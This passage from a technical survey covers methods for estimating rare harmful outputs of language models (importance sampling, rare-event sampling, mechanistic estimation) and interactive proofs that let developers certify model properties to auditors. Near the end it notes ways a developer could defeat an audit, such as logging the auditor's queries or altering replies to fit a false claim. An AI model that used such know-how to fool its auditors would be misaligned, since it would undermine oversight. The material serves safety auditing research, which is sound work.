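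Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the probability in stages. They start with many internal states and discard those in which the target token scores lowest. They then copy the rest, vary the copies slightly and repeat with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, following the same logic as counting by sampling. If they keep half each time, 30 stages are enough for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The starting states come from a fitted approximation to the real ones, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

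The best estimator depends on how harmful overestimates are compared with underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalized the two about equally, their method beat the older one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a regulator worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

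Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's replies rather than its inputs. They modified the original model internally to make harmful replies more common, then blended the altered versions with the original to keep the importance weights from varying too much. On the requests in the table, their estimates matched brute-force counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. The comparison used 10,000 samples per request, so it couldn't check estimates much below 10⁻⁴. For rarer replies, an auditor would have to trust that the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original.

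*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* takes a related approach. It measures failure rates in blended models where failure is common, then extrapolates the trend back towards the original model. The paper warns that this trend is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

### Regenerating text towards a rare property

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, can reach rare outputs without an altered model by using a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm from physics. As in power sampling, each step gives a text a new ending and a rule decides whether to keep it. Here the rule depends on a score for the property of interest:

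1. If the new text has a higher score, keep it. If it has a lower score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller the more the score has dropped.
2. Repeat many times, then make the rule stricter so that the texts drift towards higher scores.
3. Combine the texts from all the stages, and use the known strictness of each rule to work out how common each score is in the model's ordinary output.

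When the model generates the new endings and all texts have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel out of both the acceptance rule and the final correction. An auditor could therefore use prefix sampling alone to estimate the distribution of a score that depends only on the text.

The researchers tried this on TinyStories-8M, with a readability formula as the score. A high score means difficult text, which a model trained on children's stories should almost never write. They compared the method with drawing 4.2 million ordinary samples, and both approaches generated about the same number of tokens. The ordinary samples contained few or no texts with the highest scores, while the new method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could detect. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, some estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly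 100%, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The extreme texts were often long repetitions of one syllable, such as a character's name that repeated "ru" dozens of times.

The method needs a score that rises gradually, as difficulty does. A reply either contains a particular dangerous fact or doesn't, so a score for that fact is zero for almost every reply and can't guide the search. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a substitute that varies smoothly and correlates with the property of interest. An auditor might use a judge model's rating of how close a reply comes to being harmful, though nobody has yet shown that this works for a large commercial model.

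### Estimating from the network's structure

All of these methods still run the model or part of it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, hopes to calculate such probabilities mainly by analysing the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Suppose that an analysis of the model shows the conditions to be independent, and that each holds one time in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

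10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

If an output requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see the output once, but only about three million to see each condition hold once. The smaller sample is enough to estimate the output's probability only if we know that the conditions are independent, which no feasible number of samples could confirm. If they always occurred together, the output's probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

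The center's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation of the network's structure, about as long as the weights or shorter, that together do at least as well as sampling. More precisely, for any number of samples N, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

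- **Time:** It takes at most about as long as running the network N times, up to a constant factor.
- **Error:** Its mean squared error is at most V/N, where V is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. This is the error of an average over N samples.
- **Method:** It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and doesn't generalize from examples.

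(The original statement uses a tolerance ε, with N = 1/ε².) An explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, the full version gives the network a context as an additional input and requires the error condition to hold on average over random contexts.

The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but explains it with an example. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Someone who trusts sampling would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep assuming an average of 0 for the rest until it had an explanation for the 1s.

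By itself, the error condition guarantees little about rare outputs. For a rare event with probability p, V is almost exactly p. If p is 10⁻⁹ and N is a million, the condition allows a typical error of √(10⁻⁹/10⁶), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is 30 times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would meet the condition. The center's further hope, which is what matters for safety, is that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

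### Random networks and tiny trained ones

The best result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over those inputs.

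Their algorithm starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without ever running the network on an input. The summary consists of cumulants, which include the mean, the variance, the correlations between neurons, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

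Drawing N samples from a network of width n and fixed depth takes time of order N × n². Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time of order N × n if N is at least of order n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while their experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers haven't optimized the code.

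The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. In one experiment, the network output 1 if a certain value exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error under 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually have included no 1s.

Even tiny trained networks are much harder to analyze. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, many of them trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers worked out by hand that one ten-parameter network should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters, they roughly matched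 sampling.

The Alignment Research Center has not managed to match sampling on a network with 432 parameters, which gets 95.3 percent of its lists right. Its researchers identified what several of the neurons compute, including running maximums that leave out one number, but most of the others are too densely connected to separate this way. Checking every case is also infeasible, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. The center says it would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

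### Will it scale?

The argument for optimism is that a network's behaviour must have reasons. If a network's average output differs from what a simple analysis predicts by more than chance allows, something in its structure accounts for the difference, and an estimator that used that structure should do no worse than one that only checks inputs. The Alignment Research Center also proposes to build the explanation during training, updating it with each change to the weights. If this took about as much computation as the training, the total would only double. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the 2026 result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The missing inductive step is a way to update the explanation as the network learns.

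Computing probabilities from code is hard in the worst case, but this does not refute the conjecture, which requires only the accuracy that sampling already achieves. The conjecture is still very strong. Wu and colleagues point out that, if true, it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

The evidence against expecting success soon is more concrete. The algorithm for random networks works because the higher-order terms are small when the weights are random. Training can make particular terms large, and nobody knows in general how to find them. The algorithm also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. The center's idea of treating the explanation as a compressed version of the weights may fail if the network begins by applying a one-way function to its weights. Success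 would also require scaling from 432 parameters to the billions in a language model.

For now, importance sampling is more practical for anyone with logit access and a suitable altered model. If structural estimates ever work for large models, they will probably come from developers, since the explanation behind them may depend on a record of the training. An auditor given an estimate of, say, 10⁻¹² could not confirm it by sampling, because the output would also be absent from a million samples if its true probability were 10⁻⁹.

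## Can a developer prove a claim about the distribution to an auditor who has only samples?

A developer may know something about its model that an auditor would need a huge number of samples to discover. In an interactive proof, the developer, called the prover, makes a claim about the distribution and answers the auditor's questions. The auditor doesn't trust the answers, so it checks them against far fewer samples. With high probability, the auditor should accept a true claim if the prover follows the rules, and reject a claim that is far from true however the prover cheats. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of such proofs for distributions.

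### Guessing a hidden coin flip

Some claims take only a handful of samples to prove. Suppose a developer claims that its service watermarks its text, and the auditor has a copy of the model without the watermark. The auditor secretly flips a coin, takes a reply from the service on heads or from the copy on tails, and asks the developer which it was. With the watermark's secret key, the developer can nearly always tell. If there is no watermark, both sources have the same distribution, so the developer can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore convince the auditor without revealing the key. (The developer must not be able to look up the reply in its own logs.)

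*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) explains that the same classic protocol can prove that a distribution is far from uniform. If the total variation distance between the distribution and uniform is d, the best possible prover correctly identifies which of the two a sample came from with probability (1 + d)/2. The protocol can't prove that two distributions are close, because a dishonest prover can pretend not to see a difference. Proving that a distribution over N outputs is close to uniform takes at least order √N samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs that two distributions are far apart, which need only a constant number of samples.

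### Labelling samples with their probabilities

Chiesa and Gur give a simple method that works for any property. The prover sends a table with the probability of each of the N possible outputs. The auditor checks that the table has the claimed property, then uses on the order of √N samples to test whether the real distribution matches the table. This saves samples, but the auditor has to read the whole table, which has a million entries if there are a million possible outputs.

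Herman and Rothblum avoid the full table by asking only about outputs that the auditor has drawn. Suppose a prover claims that a model chooses uniformly among 10,000 outputs. A simplified version of their protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor draws 1,000 outputs and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover labels each output with its probability. Under this claim, every label is 1/10,000.
3. The auditor draws 1,000 fresh outputs, keeps them private and counts the matches between the two lists. If the labels are right, there should be about 1,000 × 1,000/10,000 = 100 matching pairs, give or take 10.
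4. The auditor asks the prover to show that the distribution's entropy is no higher than the labels imply, which here is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.29 bits.

If the model chose among 20,000 equally likely outputs, step 3 would produce only about 50 matches, showing that the claim is false. But a distribution can pass this step without being uniform. Suppose 3,000 outputs share half of the probability equally and another 15,000 share the other half equally. Two samples then match with probability 0.25/3,000 + 0.25/15,000 = 1/10,000, as claimed, although the distribution is about 0.47 away from any uniform distribution over 10,000 outputs.

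Step 4 catches this case because the true entropy is 13.71 bits, 0.42 bits more than claimed. Herman and Rothblum prove that any distribution with the claimed rate of matches that is far from the claimed uniform one must have noticeably higher entropy. The auditor tests the entropy with another hidden coin flip. On heads, the auditor draws a batch of outputs and scrambles it into a shorter string with a publicly known function. On tails, the auditor picks a random string of the same length. The prover has to say which kind of string it received. If the entropy is as low as claimed, the scrambled batches fall in a small part of the possible strings, and a prover who knows the distribution can usually recognize them. If the entropy is higher, the scrambled batches look almost perfectly random, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Using a batch makes the difference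 easier to detect, since the gap grows to about 42 bits over 100 outputs.

In the full protocol, the prover can give different outputs different labels, and the auditor checks the matches separately for each level of probability. This gives the auditor a verified histogram of how many outputs have each probability. The histogram is enough to check any label-invariant property, meaning one that stays the same if we rename the outputs. Entropy, distance from uniform and support size are label-invariant, though for support size the protocol assumes a minimum probability for each possible output. The rate of harmful replies is not label-invariant, because it depends on which outputs are likely.

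For these properties, a prover cuts the number of samples the auditor needs from order N/log N to order √N. For a million possible outputs, that is 1,000 samples instead of 70,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For long text, √N is still far too many. Herman and Rothblum prove that the √N rate can't be much improved, because the auditor can't check the labels until some output repeats.

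An auditor can need fewer samples with conditional sampling, which lets them restrict the distribution to chosen sets of outputs. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs for such auditors, where the number of samples grows only as a power of log N.

### Committing to a whole distribution

Cryptography extends such proofs beyond label-invariant properties. Herman and Rothblum (2024), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, cover every property that a computer could check in polynomial time if it had the full table of probabilities. The prover commits to the table instead of sending it, using a collision-resistant hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

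For example, a model might produce the outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The prover arranges these outputs and their probabilities as the leaves of a tree. Each higher node contains a fingerprint of the two nodes below it and the sum of their probabilities. The two middle nodes each have a sum of 0.5, and the root has a sum of 1. The prover sends only the root.

If the auditor later asks for the probability of 10, the prover reveals 0.3, its neighbour's 0.2, and the two middle nodes. The auditor checks that 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, that 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and that the fingerprints match. To change an answer after sending the root, the prover would need two inputs with the same fingerprint. The auditor also learns the cumulative probability of 10, which is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With a million outputs, the prover reveals nodes from only about 20 levels of the tree for each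 question.

The auditor then tests whether the committed distribution matches the real one, using order √N/ε² samples, where ε is the total variation distance the test must detect. A second cryptographic proof shows that the committed distribution has the claimed property. The guarantee holds only against provers who can't break the hash function, whereas the 2022 protocol is secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

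### What the prover has to know

These protocols save work for the auditor but not for the prover. In the 2022 protocol, an honest prover needs more than polynomial time to answer the entropy challenge. Herman and Rothblum reduced this to polynomial time in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023), but the prover still has to learn roughly the whole distribution.

Herman and Rothblum (2025) show in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* that, for several natural properties, reducing the number of samples the auditor needs requires the honest prover to collect far more than a test would. One such property is being uniform over some unknown set of outputs. An auditor working alone can test this with order N^(2/3) samples, where N is the number of possible outputs, or about 10,000 samples when N is a million. In any proof, either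 the auditor needs just as many samples or the honest prover needs order N, about a million. A developer who had already run the 10,000-sample test would therefore have to collect far more data to prove the result to an auditor who draws fewer samples. This also applies to proofs that rely on cryptography.

It assumes that the prover learns about the distribution by sampling. A developer can calculate the probability of any complete transcript, so it could label transcripts correctly without drawing any. But the number of possible transcripts, N, is so large that the auditor could never draw √N of them. There may be few enough possible final answers, but when they follow long reasoning traces, the developer would have to estimate their probabilities by sampling too. With N = 1 million possible answers and a target distance of ε = 0.1, that takes on the order of N/ε² = 100 million runs of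 the model. A large company could perhaps afford this, but it would be expensive for a claim about entropy.

### Proving how often something happens

Most audits measure a rate, such as the share of answers that are wrong or dangerous. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) design proofs for such rates in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. Here the unknown distribution D is over inputs, such as users' questions, and not over the model's outputs. For each input x, a fixed rule gives f(x) = 1 if the model's output has some property and 0 if not. The developer claims that the average of f(x) over D is σ.

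The paper counts the work of collecting an input separately from the work of evaluating it, which means running the model on it and judging the output. Evaluating can take much more work, for example if a doctor has to read every answer.

Suppose the developer claims that 5 percent of answers to medical questions are dangerous. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true rate is within 0.5 percentage points of it and reject it if the true rate is more than 1.5 points away. The gap g between these tolerances is 1 point, or 0.01. If the true rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 points from the claim, the protocol guarantees nothing. A smaller gap makes the audit more precise but takes more work. The table shows the orders of growth at g = 0.01, without constants.

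| Audit | Inputs the auditor obtains | Outputs the auditor evaluates | Outputs the developer evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 1/g² = 10,000 | 1/g² = 10,000 | 0 |
| Real inputs, with a proof | 1/g² = 10,000 | 1/g = 100 | 1/g² = 10,000 |
| Generated inputs, with a proof | 1/g = 100 | 1/g = 100 | 1/g² = 10,000 |

The simplest version for real inputs is a spot check. The auditor collects inputs and sends them all to the developer, who returns a 0 or 1 for each. The auditor checks that the average is close enough to 5 percent, then evaluates a few randomly chosen inputs and rejects if any result differs from the developer's.

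With the paper's constants and a 5 percent limit on each kind of error, the auditor collects about 351,000 inputs. The share of dangerous answers among them will almost certainly be within g/4 of the true rate. If the claim is off by more than 1.5 points, the developer must give false results for more than g/4 of the inputs, or one in 400, to make the average look acceptable. About 1,500 random checks have a 97.5 percent chance of finding at least one of these false results. An auditor working alone could reach the same overall error limit by collecting and evaluating about 74,000 inputs. The proof therefore cuts the auditor's evaluations about fiftyfold but requires nearly five times as many inputs, so it is worthwhile only if inputs are easy to collect and evaluations are hard to perform.

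However much the auditor interacts with the developer, the auditor still needs order 1/g² real inputs when the rates are well away from 0 and 1. Suppose the auditor should accept a population with a dangerous-answer rate of 5.5 percent and reject one with a rate of 7.5 percent. A cheating developer in the second case can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first. Only the auditor's own inputs can then reveal the difference, and telling two such rates apart takes order 1/g² of them. Couteau and colleagues note that claims near 0 can need fewer inputs. If the developer claims that dangerous answers never occur, the rule of three applies, and about 300 inputs with no dangerous answers are enough to reject rates above 1 percent.

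### Choosing the generator's random bits

The auditor can avoid collecting so many inputs if a public program generates them from random bits. The same bits always produce the same input, so the developer and auditor can agree on a large set of inputs by sharing a short seed. The developer evaluates the whole set, while the auditor generates and evaluates only the inputs it checks. The auditor can't let the developer collect real inputs, because the developer might choose only questions that the model answers well.

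A single run by the developer can also serve several auditors. Everyone first fixes the model, the generator and the rules for judging outputs, and then a public lottery draw determines the inputs. The developer runs the model on them once, and each auditor makes separate spot checks. Covering 100 criteria takes only about twice as many inputs as covering one. Each auditor must keep its choice of checks secret until the developer has answered.

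The certificate applies only to the generated inputs. The rate in real use can differ by as much as the total variation distance between generated and real inputs. The protocol doesn't measure this distance, and even a modest one, such as 0.1, would be ten times as large as a gap of 0.01.

### Protecting the auditor's samples

An auditor may not want to show the developer the samples, which could include medical records or private conversations. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, study proofs that limit what the prover can learn about any one sample. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one sample changes the probability of any set of possible exchanges by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. (This ε measures privacy, not distance.)

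The earlier protocols rely on the auditor keeping some random choices secret, an advantage that strong privacy removes. Chiesa and Gur showed that this secrecy sometimes lets an auditor manage with exponentially fewer samples. An auditor who sends the prover only random bits can't save nearly as many, because the number of samples multiplied by the length of the exchange must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. Du and colleagues prove that with s samples and ε below about 1/√s, secret choices no longer help in protocols with one question and one reply. For 10,000 samples, that threshold is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

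This is because a strongly private question hardly depends on the particular samples drawn, so a prover who knows the distribution could work out a question that the auditor was likely to send. Secret choices become useful again when ε is at least of order log s, which is very weak privacy. In a November 2026 revision, Du and colleagues withdrew their earlier claims about private versions of proofs that rely on cryptography.

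### Fitting the proofs to real models

A rate is the most practical claim for a developer to prove, because the developer only has to run the model to estimate it, even if the exact probabilities are intractable. But Couteau and colleagues assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot at temperature 1 may answer the same question safely for the developer and dangerously for the auditor, so an honest developer could fail the spot check. One solution is to count the model's random bits as part of the input and let the auditor rerun the model with the same bits. The serving software would also have to be reproducible, and Price and colleagues found that it often isn't.

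People can also judge the same answer differently. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates some disagreement, but the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ when the two sides disagree on a share κ of inputs. At g = 0.01, they have to agree on more than 99.5 percent of inputs for any gap to remain, and even a disagreement rate of 0.2 percent would nearly triple the number of inputs needed. Doctors judging medical advice may well disagree more often than that, so the auditor would have to accept a wider gap.

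The developer often runs the service that supplies the samples, but the protocols assume a fixed distribution and, in many cases, samples that the prover can't see. A developer who recognizes the auditor's account could log every reply and use the log to work out the auditor's hidden coin flips, or change the model's replies to match a false claim. The auditor could avoid this by running the weights privately or getting samples from an independent host.

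Even a valid proof covers only the configuration and inputs that the auditor tested. Couteau and colleagues state that any change to the model, the generator or the judging rule requires a new certificate, and their guarantee does not cover an owner who changes the model after learning the audit set. They also say they are not proposing a complete auditing system. The work on these proofs is theoretical, and no one appears to have published results from running one of the protocols on a large language model.
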